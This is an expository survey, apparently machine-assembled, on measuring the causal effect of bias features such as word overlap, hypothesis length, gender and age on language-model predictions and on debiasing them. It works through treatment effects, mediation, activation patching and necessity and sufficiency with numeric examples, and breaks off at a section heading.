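# Estimating the Causal Effect of Bias Features on Language-Model Predictions, and Using It to Debias Them

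## Bias features in prompted language models, and the basic ideas of causal inference

A bias feature is a property of an input text that shifts a language model's answer further than the task justifies. A model that compares two sentences may be more likely to answer "the second follows from the first" merely because they share many words, and a model that screens job applications may score the same record differently under a man's name and a woman's. To measure the feature's causal effect, we need to estimate how the model would have answered if the feature had been absent and everything else had been the same. Researchers have taken the tools for this from statistics and the social sciences. Some have also used the estimated effect to correct the model's answers, which is called debiasing.

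Large language models are neural networks trained on huge collections of text to predict each next word from the words before it. In *Causality for Large Language Models*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024) attribute both the fluency and the biases of these models to that training, which picks up statistical regularities in text whether or not they reflect causal relationships. A prompted language model performs a task from its input text alone, with no retraining for that task. The user writes the instructions and the case into one piece of text, the prompt, and the model continues it.

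### From prompt to probabilities

Much of the research on bias features uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) discusses an example from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". This premise entails the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock". The hypothesis "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" may or may not be true, so the correct label is neutral. The hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts the premise.

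To put such items to a prompted model, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Pushing the Multi-Bias Elimination Boundary of LLMs*, write an instruction to examine the two sentences and answer "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) as a candidate for the next position. The experimenter keeps only the scores of the tokens that stand for a label. These can be the label words themselves, or "Yes" and "No", or option letters, as in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025). The usual conversion into probabilities, which *Modeling Data Diversity for Joint Instance and Verbalizer Selection in Cold-Start Scenarios* (2025) sets out for models that fill in a masked word, works the same way for the next word:

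$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_y(x))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(s_{y'}(x))}$$

Here $s_y(x)$ is the score of the token for label $y$ after the input $x$, and the sum runs over the permitted labels. The prediction is the label with the highest probability.

Suppose a model gives scores of 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction (the numbers are invented). The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The log-odds of entailment against neutral, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, is the difference between their scores, 1. If the hypothesis is changed to share fewer words with the premise, and this lowers the entailment score to 1.2, the probability of entailment drops to 0.47. Entailment is still the prediction, so an experimenter who counted only changed answers would miss the shift.

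Some experimenters compute a score from only the chosen option and its probability. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the model three lettered options, with A for entailment. They started from 0.5 and added half the probability of the chosen letter if it was A, or subtracted half if it was B or C. An "A" with probability 0.8 therefore scores 0.9 and a "B" with the same probability scores 0.1, which is enough to rank items by confidence.

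### Where bias features come from

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI. For each photo caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan and colleagues found that workers often generalised or dropped details to get an entailed sentence, added a purpose or an adjective to get a neutral one, and negated something to get a contradiction. The bamboo item shows all three habits. Length is also related to the label. Of the entailed hypotheses, 60% have seven tokens or fewer, while the median neutral one has nine, and half of all hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis got 67.0% of SNLI labels right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a later collection from more varied genres, it got 53.9% against 35.4%. The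 instructions to the workers probably contributed, because their sample item turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses.

Word overlap is another such regularity. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the rule "if all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, answer entailment", and 261 that contradict it. They then built HANS, a test set in which the rule gives the wrong answer half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The four models they trained on MNLI almost always answered "entailment" on HANS.

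More recently, *UNMASK* (2026) reported that BERT-base, a small model of that generation, scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS as a whole, and 9.5% on the overlap pairs where the rule misleads. Sun and colleagues prompted ChatGPT-4o-latest in 2025 and got almost the same accuracy on MNLI, 84.5%, but 83.8% on HANS. So two models can be equally accurate on ordinary items and depend on a shortcut to very different degrees, and findings about small trained classifiers need to be tested again on prompted models.

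Sun and colleagues ran that test for several features. For sentence length, they drew two sets of 3,000 items, each with the three labels in equal shares. When the hypothesis was more than five words shorter than the premise, ChatGPT-4o-latest answered "entailment" for 43.7% of items and "neutral" for 21.7%. When it was more than five words longer, the model answered "entailment" for 31.4% and "neutral" for 40.1%. They found a similar lean towards "entailment" when the two sentences shared many words, when their meanings were very similar, when there was a speculative word such as "might", and when the premise mentioned a mostly male occupation and the hypothesis had a male subject.

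A prompted model's shortcuts need not come from NLI datasets. McKenna and colleagues traced two of them to the general training text. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were each about twice as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they had labeled the hypothesis true in a separate query, which suggests that they were recalling the statement instead of inferring it from the premise. They were also 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to make that error when the premise used a rarer expression than the hypothesis.

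*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) found the word-frequency shortcut again in newer models. Without extra NLI training, LLaMA-3-70B scored 84.3 on items where frequency favors the right answer and 70.6 on items where it favors the wrong one, on a scale where 50 is chance. The paper also explains why the shortcut often works. Specific words entail general ones ("whisper" entails "talk"), and general words are more common. In the lexical database WordNet, the more general verb of a pair is on average about three times as frequent. A bias feature can therefore be partly informative about the correct answer, which makes "further than the task justifies" the difficult part of the definition.

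The regularities persist when models write the hypotheses instead of people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b. Classifiers given only the hypothesis reached 86–96% accuracy on the resulting data, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" to contradict a premise more than 10,000 times.

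### Descriptive and normative bias

Using length as a shortcut and reacting to an applicant's gender are both called bias, though only the reaction to gender sounds unjust. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017) uses the term descriptively, to mean deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. In the figures it quotes, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers, which deviates from their share of the population. Whether that is also morally wrong depends on a moral standard and on further facts. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) argues that any useful function has predispositions because it responds to its inputs, so the word that needs defining is "harmful".

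The normative sense defines bias by the harm it causes. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on social bias in language technology and found that many never stated which behaviour was harmful, how, to whom and why. They distinguish allocational harms, where a system distributes jobs or other resources unfairly between groups, from representational harms, where it demeans a group or leaves it out. They excluded work on "hypothesis-only bias", the kind found in SNLI, because it uses the word in a different sense.

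The two literatures have more in common than that exclusion implies. According to *AI biases as asymmetries*, a bias can be unacceptable because it makes a system less accurate, distributes something unfairly, or departs from a valid rule of reasoning. The length shortcut makes a model less accurate. A hiring score that changes with gender can be unfair even if gender predicted the outcome in past data. In both cases, a causal estimate measures how much the output changes when the feature changes, and the same methods work for dataset shortcuts and demographic cues. Judging whether that change is wrong requires a separate standard, which is the correct label in NLI and a norm about what may be considered in hiring.

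### Potential outcomes, confounders and causal graphs

Causal inference came late to language processing, which had mostly aimed at accurate prediction and can use any correlation, causal or not, for that purpose. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) surveyed the scattered existing work and sorted it into two areas. In the first, social scientists used text to estimate effects in the world, such as the effect of a writing style on readers. In the second, language researchers used causal ideas to make their own systems more robust, fair and explainable, and the study of bias features grew out of this work. The systems in the survey were mostly classifiers trained for one task. Three years later, Wu and colleagues listed causal techniques for every stage of a large language model's development, including debiasing at inference, when the model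 is in use.

Feder and colleagues introduce the basic ideas with the example of an online forum whose users choose a male or a female icon. The potential outcomes for a post are $Y(1)$, the number of likes it would receive with the female icon, and $Y(0)$, the number it would receive with the male icon. Their difference is the effect of the icon on that post. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, which the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. Researchers therefore usually estimate an average over many cases, the average treatment effect.

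Observation, which compares posts as they occur, can be badly misleading. If the male icon is the default, only experienced users change it, and experienced users write more popular posts, then posts with the female icon will collect more likes even if the icon has no effect. Experience is a confounder, a common cause of the feature (the icon) and the outcome (the likes). An intervention sets the feature from outside. If the forum chose each icon by a coin toss, experience could no longer influence the choice.

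A causal graph records such assumptions as points joined by arrows, each running from a possible cause to its effect. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out an influence. In the graph for the length shortcut, the label for which the crowd worker had to write a sentence has arrows to the meaning and the length of the hypothesis, and each of these has an arrow to the model's answer. The label is therefore a confounder of length and answer. Even if length had no effect on the answer, short hypotheses would still get "entailment" more often, because more of them really are entailed. Sun and colleagues also place a common cause behind meaning and bias, but don't specify what it is.

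The two sets have equal shares of labels, which closes the route through the label at the top of the diamond but leaves other routes open. A worker who makes a hypothesis by deleting words from the premise produces a short sentence full of the premise's words, and this overlap may explain part of the gap between 43.7% and 31.4%. The two sets also contain different premises. The comparison is good evidence that ChatGPT-4o-latest answers differently on the two kinds of item, but weaker evidence that length is the reason.

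A mediator lies on the causal path between a cause and an outcome. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought), a bias feature may alter the reasoning, which may then alter the answer. The influence through the reasoning is the indirect effect, the influence that bypasses it is the direct effect, and the whole influence is the total effect. Confusing a mediator with a confounder is a serious mistake because adjusting for a confounder removes a distortion, while holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect itself.

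### Running the same input twice

Causal effects are unusually easy to study in a language model because an experimenter can observe both potential outcomes for a single item. A patient either takes the drug or does not, but an experimenter can give a model with fixed weights the same prompt twice, once with the feature and once without, and nothing from one run carries over to the other. Feder and colleagues write each potential outcome as $f(X(z))$, where $f$ is the model and $X(z)$ is the text as it would have read had the feature taken the value $z$. In their example, a classifier reads clinical notes from several hospitals with different house styles, and they ask whether its diagnosis changes when the hospital changes but the patient's condition does not.

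Although $f$ is easy to run, the counterfactual text $X(z)$ is hard to produce, because one can rarely change a text in only one respect. For example, cutting "to help provide for her family" from the neutral bamboo hypothesis shortens it but also changes the correct label, since what remains, that a woman is selling bamboo sticks, follows from the premise. A model that switches from "neutral" to "entailment" after this cut is therefore correct both times.

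Feder and colleagues describe cases where even what to edit is unclear. Someone converting a text from American to British English will change "colors" to "colours", but whether they should also change "congress" to "parliament" depends on whether the text's content counts as a consequence of where it was written. Writers asked to remove negation from NLI items may replace it with another shortcut.

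The size of the problem can sometimes be measured. McKenna and colleagues replaced the verb phrase of each premise with a random one of a fitting type, so that the hypothesis should no longer follow. In one item, the premise that George Bush was Governor of Texas became the premise that he resided there. When they checked the new pairs by hand, 86.6% were as intended and 3.8% were undecidable. In the remaining 9.6%, the new premise did entail the hypothesis, so the experiment would score a correct answer of "entailment" as an error.

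## The average effect of a feature on a model's output

Suppose for the moment that an experimenter could edit texts perfectly, changing one feature and nothing else. Write $Z = 1$ when a text has the feature, for instance high word overlap, and $Z = 0$ when it does not. Every input $i$ then has two versions, $x_i(1)$ and $x_i(0)$, and the individual effect of the feature is the difference between the model's outputs on them:

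$$\tau_i = f(x_i(1)) - f(x_i(0))$$

The output $f$ might be the probability that the model gives to "entailment". The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of these differences, written with the symbol $\mathbb{E}$, over all the inputs of interest:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[f(X(1)) - f(X(0))]$$

One can also average over only the inputs that already have the feature, or only those that lack it. The results are the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) and on the untreated (ATU):

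$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}[f(X(1)) - f(X(0)) \mid Z = 1], \qquad \text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}[f(X(1)) - f(X(0)) \mid Z = 0]$$

The ATT is the average amount by which removing the feature would lower the model's output on texts that have it. The ATU is the average amount by which adding the feature would raise the output on texts that lack it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) defines all three effects for reward models, which score the responses of other models, and warns that there is no reason to expect them to be equal. A developer who wants to correct a model's answers on high-overlap pairs needs the ATT. A developer who worries that people will copy words from the premise to get a favorable answer needs the ATU.

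Researchers who try to explain models' predictions also call the ATE the causal concept effect. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined it as the effect of a "concept", such as the presence of a car, on an image classifier's output. Their definition includes the process that generates the inputs, so a concept's effect on the same classifier can differ between datasets. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, apply it to text and call the effect for a single input the individual causal concept effect. If $f$ returns the probabilities of all the labels, the effect has one entry per label, and the entries sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

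### Why comparing average outputs misleads

Most datasets contain only one version of each text, either with the feature or without it. The difference between the model's average output on texts with the feature and its average output on texts without it can be a wrong estimate of the feature's effect. The following invented numbers for 200 NLI pairs show why.

| | High-overlap pairs | Mean probability of "entailment" | Low-overlap pairs | Mean probability of "entailment" | Difference |
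|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True entailments | 80 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Other pairs | 20 | 0.40 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All pairs | 100 | 0.84 | 100 | 0.395 | 0.445 |

The naive difference is 0.445, but the effect of overlap is only 0.10 among true entailments and 0.20 among the other pairs. Most of the gap arises because 80% of the high-overlap pairs are entailments, compared with only 30% of the low-overlap pairs. A model that ignored overlap and got every pair right would show a naive difference of 0.50.

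To remove this distortion, compare pairs with the same true label, then average the two differences according to how common each label is. Of the 200 pairs, 110 are true entailments and 90 are not:

$$\text{ATE} = \tfrac{110}{200} \times 0.10 + \tfrac{90}{200} \times 0.20 = 0.145$$

The ATT uses the mix of labels among the high-overlap pairs, and the ATU the mix among the low-overlap pairs:

$$\text{ATT} = 0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.12, \qquad \text{ATU} = 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.7 \times 0.20 = 0.17$$

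The naive difference of 0.445 is the ATT of 0.12 plus 0.325. Without their high overlap, the 100 high-overlap pairs would average 0.72 instead of 0.84, which is still 0.325 above the low-overlap pairs. A debiasing method that subtracted 0.445 from the probability of every high-overlap pair would remove nearly four times the feature's average effect on those pairs, and most of what it removed would be the model's correct response to the true label.

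These figures hold only if the true label is the only confounder. Suppose every high-overlap pair also had a short hypothesis, every low-overlap pair had a long one, and a short hypothesis by itself raised the probability by 0.05. The ATE of overlap would then be 0.095. It couldn't be calculated from these 200 pairs alone, because none combine high overlap with a long hypothesis or low overlap with a short one.

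Feder and colleagues list the general conditions for this kind of adjustment. Conditional ignorability means that, among texts with the same values of the measured confounders, whether a text has the feature is unrelated to its potential outcomes. Positivity, also called overlap (unrelated to word overlap), means that texts of every relevant kind occur both with and without the feature. Consistency means that the feature has a single version, or that all its versions have the same effect. In the forum example, it would fail if red and blue female icons drew different numbers of likes and nobody had recorded the color.

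An applicant's race can easily violate consistency, because a prompt can signal it in several ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares cues such as names and dialogue histories on identical prompts. When GPT-5.2 answered requests for legal advice, some cues made positive replies more frequent for Black users and others made them less frequent. A careful auditor would therefore report the effect of the particular cue used rather than a single effect of race.

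The same confounding can distort explanations of models. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network gave the same answer when they changed only a bar's color, so the causal concept effect of color was zero. TCAV, an explanation method that relies on correlation, still gave color an importance score of 1.0.

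### Total, direct and indirect effects

Changing a feature "and nothing else" is ambiguous when the feature affects other features. For example, women are more likely than men to have a career gap. An experimenter who changes the gender on an application could leave the career gap as it is, or change it to what it would have been for an applicant of the other gender. Gat and colleagues always hold confounders fixed, but they hold mediators, such as the career gap, fixed only when they want to estimate the direct effect.

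Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the definitions. Let $Z$ be gender (0 for a man, 1 for a woman), let $M$ be the mediator, here a career gap, and let $Y(z, m)$ be the decision for an applicant with gender $z$ and gap $m$. $M(z)$ is the gap that the applicant would have with gender $z$. The total effect lets the gap follow gender:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))]$$

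The controlled direct effect sets the gap to the same value $m$ for everyone:

$$\text{CDE}(m) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, m) - Y(0, m)]$$

The natural direct effect changes gender but leaves each applicant with the gap that he or she would have had as a man:

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))]$$

The natural indirect effect keeps the applicant a man but gives him the gap that he would have had as a woman:

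$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))]$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of men and 40% of women have a career gap, and that a screening model's output depends only on gender and the gap. The model selects men for an interview with probability 0.60 if they have no gap and 0.50 if they have one. For women, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.32.

| Effect | Comparison | Value |
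|---|---|---|
| Total | women as they are (0.50) with men as they are (0.59) | −0.09 |
| Controlled direct, no gap | women without a gap (0.62) with men without a gap (0.60) | +0.02 |
| Controlled direct, gap | women with a gap (0.32) with men with a gap (0.50) | −0.18 |
| Natural direct | women with gaps as rare as men's (0.59) with men as they are (0.59) | 0.00 |
| Natural indirect | men with gaps as common as women's (0.56) with men as they are (0.59) | −0.03 |

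The total effect measures how many interviews women would lose under this model, but disputes over discrimination usually concern a direct effect. Pearl quotes a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. He expresses this question as the natural direct effect. That effect is zero here, although the model penalizes a career gap three times as heavily in women as in men, because it is a weighted average of the two controlled effects. The small advantage of the many women without a gap cancels the large disadvantage of the few with one. The natural indirect effect predicts the difference between women and men that would remain if the employer hid gender but not the career gap, provided that the model then treated everybody as it now treats men.

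One might expect the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total, but here they sum to −0.03 instead of −0.09. The identity that always holds uses the indirect effect of the reverse change, from woman to man:

$$\text{TE}_{0 \to 1} = \text{NDE}_{0 \to 1} - \text{NIE}_{1 \to 0}$$

The formula follows from subtracting $\mathbb{E}[Y(1, M(0))]$ from the first term of the total effect and adding it back. In the example, the direct effect is 0 and women would gain 0.09 if their gaps became as rare as men's, so the total effect is 0 − 0.09 = −0.09. In a linear model, where a gap lowers everyone's chances by the same amount, reversing the change only reverses the sign of the indirect effect, so the usual sum TE = NDE + NIE holds.

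Two good studies of gender in hiring can therefore disagree because they estimate different effects. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each model pairs of applications with the same education and employment history but different names. This measures a direct effect, averaged over the histories the researchers chose to write.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) estimated total effects instead. In their artificial world, gender affects an applicant's quality label only through variables such as education and work experience. When they switched an applicant's gender, they recalculated those variables and had GPT-4o write the personal statement again. They added up the absolute changes in the label probabilities. The average was 0.208 for GPT-4o as the judge and 0.432 for DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model they had trained on the artificial data, while the true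 effect in that world was 0.369. A model could match the true effect without responding to gender itself, so these numbers alone are not evidence of discrimination.

### Mediators inside the network

The natural effects involve a combination that never occurs on its own. For example, $Y(1, M(0))$ is the outcome for a woman with the gap she would have had as a man. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that no physical experiment can produce some of these combinations. It presents a stricter approach that keeps the controlled direct effect but doesn't define an indirect effect. If the mediator is part of a language model's own computation, the experimenter can produce the combination by running the model without the feature, saving the mediator's value, and inserting it into a second run with the feature.

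In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured total and indirect effects to locate gender bias inside GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these to 31.5% and 2.4%, and this change is the total effect of the edit. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text but set one neuron, or one attention head (a component that passes information between words), to its value from the edited run. In a related test with the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

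Many researchers call this method activation patching. It is now common enough that *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) organizes the study of models' internal mechanisms around the choice of mediator. *What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) applied the method to debiased versions of BERT and GPT-2 and found the largest changes in the first two layers. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to sets of components.

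The direction of the replacement matters here too. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce a behavior. Disabling one changes nothing because the other still works. Restoring one in a run where both are disabled brings the behavior back. An experimenter who only disabled one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

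Results also depend on how the experimenter makes the comparison text. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL. When they added random noise to the subject of a sentence, the largest effect of any group of layers was two to five times as large as when they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They suspect that noise puts the network into states it would not otherwise enter. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which divides a gender effect among layers, accordingly presents its numbers as changes under controlled replacement, not as natural causal pathways.

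### Probability, log-odds or changed answers

So far, the overlap example has measured the effect on probabilities, where it is smaller for true entailments (0.10) than for other pairs (0.20). On the log-odds of "entailment" against the other two labels together, the effect is larger for true entailments (1.21) than for other pairs (0.98), if each pair has the mean probability of its group. The ATT (1.16) is also larger than the ATU (1.05), whereas on probabilities it was smaller. If we instead count changed answers, and the model answers "entailment" whenever its probability is above one half, overlap has no effect.

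The reversal occurs because log-odds magnify differences near 0 and 1. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but it raises a probability of 0.99 only to about 0.999. An effect that is constant on one scale therefore varies on the other. A claim that a bias is "stronger" for one type of input is incomplete without the scale.

Ratios can produce even larger numbers. Vig and colleagues measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. For "nurse", an edit raised this ratio from 0.14 to 13.1, which they report as a proportional increase of about 92.6. The same edit raised the probability of "he" by 28.4 percentage points and the log-odds of "he" against "she" by about 4.6. A few prompts with tiny starting ratios can dominate an average of such proportional increases. Vig and colleagues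 repeated their analyses with other measures, including differences between probabilities, and reached the same conclusions.

A poor choice of scale can also hide effects. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads that make the model less likely to give the right answer on this task. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names in the prompts, they detected both heads from the change in log-odds but only one from the change in probability. One likely reason is that a probability already close to zero can't fall much further.

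The best scale depends on the purpose. Changed answers are the natural measure for an audit of decisions, because an applicant cares whether a "no" would have been a "yes", though detecting an effect this way may take more pairs. Probabilities suit a system that passes its scores on to a person or another program. Log-odds are useful for studying how the model works. They also suit debiasing methods that subtract an effect from the model's scores, because subtracting on that scale cannot produce a probability below 0 or above 1.

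### Effects that cancel out

An average effect near zero, on any scale, can mean that a feature does nothing or that it pushes different inputs in opposite directions. For example, Gao and colleagues prompted each model for a "yes" or "no" on 48,048 pairs of applications, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, answered "yes" for the man 0.11 percentage points more often, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. But it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,422 pairs, about 7%. The man got the "yes" in 1,738 of these and the woman in 1,684.

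Their pairs of Black and white applicants include an even larger contrast. GPT-oss-120b, from August 2025, gave different answers in 11.7% of the 24,024 pairs, but its average gap was only 0.16 points. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave different answers in just 5.8% of the pairs, but these mostly favored white applicants, so its average gap was 2.12 points. GPT-3.5-turbo therefore depends far more on the name when measured by the average gap, but less when measured by the share of changed answers.

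Some of those cases may be due to the names themselves rather than to gender or race. The applicants in a pair have different names, and a model close to its threshold might also change its answer between two names of the same gender and race. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how often that happens.

If the opposite effects belong to recognizable groups, reporting the average for each group reveals them. Feder and colleagues call this the conditional average treatment effect. The values of 0.10 and 0.20 in the overlap example are two such effects. In the hiring example, separating applicants with and without a career gap revealed a penalty that was hidden in the natural direct effect because it averages over both groups. When the groups are unknown, one can average the absolute values of the individual effects, as Toker and colleagues do. This prevents opposite effects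 from cancelling, but it also prevents noise from cancelling, so even a harmless rewording gives a result above zero.

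## Telling bias from task signal

A feature can legitimately affect a model's output. For example, deleting "not" from "The food was not good" should raise the predicted probability of a positive review. An average treatment effect on the output is therefore not enough to show bias. It has to be compared with the effect of the same change on the correct answer.

Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be the correct label of a text with and without the feature, coded as 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and let $f$ be the probability that the model gives to "positive". The bias is the difference between the effect on the model and the effect on the label:

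$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}[f(X(1)) - f(X(0))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

*Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) trains classifiers to make the two effects equal. One of its examples is a numeric rating such as "8/10" inside a film review. If the rest of the review is ambiguous, the rating is good evidence of what the reviewer thought, and deleting it may lower accuracy. If the rest is clearly negative, a classifier that relies too heavily on the rating will get the review wrong, and only this excess reliance is bias.

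The difference can also be negative, when a model responds to a feature less than the task requires. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the compulsory draft in the United States, which applies to men but not women. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when groups should be treated differently, and found that existing methods for reducing bias can backfire. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models fall back on equal treatment because it is easier than working out which differences matter. Having the models identify the relevant differences before deciding improved results across four benchmarks.

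For some features, the effect on the label is obvious. Replacing "Spielberg" in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" with another director's name leaves the review positive, so the name has no effect on the label, and any effect it has on the model's prediction is bias. The word "not" affects the label, but only in combination with other words. Some features are harder to classify because people disagree about whether they should matter.

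### A disputed feature: the patient's age

A 2025 systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, cites a study in which GPT recommended urgent care more often to older people. The review counts this as age-related bias, but a doctor might object that the same symptom is often more dangerous at 80 than at 25.

In an invented example, urgent care is the right advice for 30% of younger patients and 45% of older patients with a certain complaint, but a model recommends it to 35% of the younger patients and 60% of the older ones. Age changes the model's recommendation rate by 25 percentage points and the correct rate by 15, so the bias is the difference, 10 points. If the complaint were equally dangerous at every age, all 25 points would be bias. If the correct rates differed by 30 points, the model would respond too little to age.

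The standard therefore has to be specific to the medical condition. *Assessing Large Language Model Performance Related to Aging in Genetic Conditions*, which tested GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70b-chat, sorts conditions into three groups: those that occur only in childhood or only in adulthood, those whose presentation or management changes with age, and those that don't change with age. A model's response to age is suspect mainly in the last group.

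Experts can also judge in each case whether the answers should differ. For *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared answers to pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity. In 91% of cases, they judged that the ideal answers should not differ. They found an overall bias rate of 0.26. An auditor who counted every difference as bias would risk penalizing correct answers in the other 9%.

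If the correct answers are known, one can check whether a feature makes the model more accurate. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) did this for a model that predicts where a person will go next. Adding shuffled sociodemographic attributes lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, so the model clearly used the attributes. Adding people's true attributes raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, though with only 1,000 cases the test could have missed a small benefit.

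Records of past decisions are a risky source of correct answers. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* uses anorexia as its test case partly because doctors have historically underdiagnosed it in men. Anyone who estimated the effect of gender from old diagnoses would be treating that underdiagnosis as correct.

Better data would settle how often a symptom is dangerous at 80, but not whether a scarce treatment should go to younger patients first, which is a question of values. Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive from normative benchmarks in the same way, and argue that the two need different interpretations and remedies.

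### Necessity and sufficiency

The difference between a director's name and "not" can be defined precisely. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, borrow two quantities from the theory of causation. Let $Z$ be 1 if a text has the feature and 0 if it does not, let $W$ be the rest of the text, and let $y$ be a label. $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are again the correct labels with and without the feature. The probability of necessity (PN) applies to texts that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else replaced the feature:

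$$\text{PN}(w) = P\big(Y(0) \neq y \mid Z = 1,\ W = w,\ Y(1) = y\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to texts that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label:

$$\text{PS}(w) = P\big(Y(1) = y \mid Z = 0,\ W = w,\ Y(0) \neq y\big)$$

PN and PS both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts. They call a feature spurious to the extent that its PS falls short of 1. They divide spurious features into irrelevant ones, such as a director's name, which have a low PN, and necessary ones, which have a high PN. Their example of a necessary feature is "not" in the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", paired with the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but a reader couldn't tell that if "not" were blanked out.

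Negation usually matters, but the statement that a woman "angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" contradicts the premise that she was happy, with or without the "not". A film title, which is usually irrelevant, matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples and then labeled the new texts themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. They reported no estimates of PS.

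The estimated effect of word overlap depends heavily on the choice of replacements. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "doctor" to "guard" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and makes the label neutral, but changing "The actor" to "An actor" reduces the overlap without changing the label. Random replacements mostly change the meaning, so the estimate is high. With synonyms only, it would be close to zero. Overlap is therefore task signal if it refers to the particular words the sentences share, and a bias feature if it refers only to the fact that they share words.

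Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, use the terms "necessity" and "sufficiency" for a different quantity. They switch off one element of a BERT classifier's final layer at a time and calculate both scores from the change in the classifier's output, which measures an effect on the model. A shortcut that the classifier relies on could score highly even if it had no effect on the correct label. Zhou and Zhu also reweight the training examples to counter such shortcuts.

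### Which features can safely be removed

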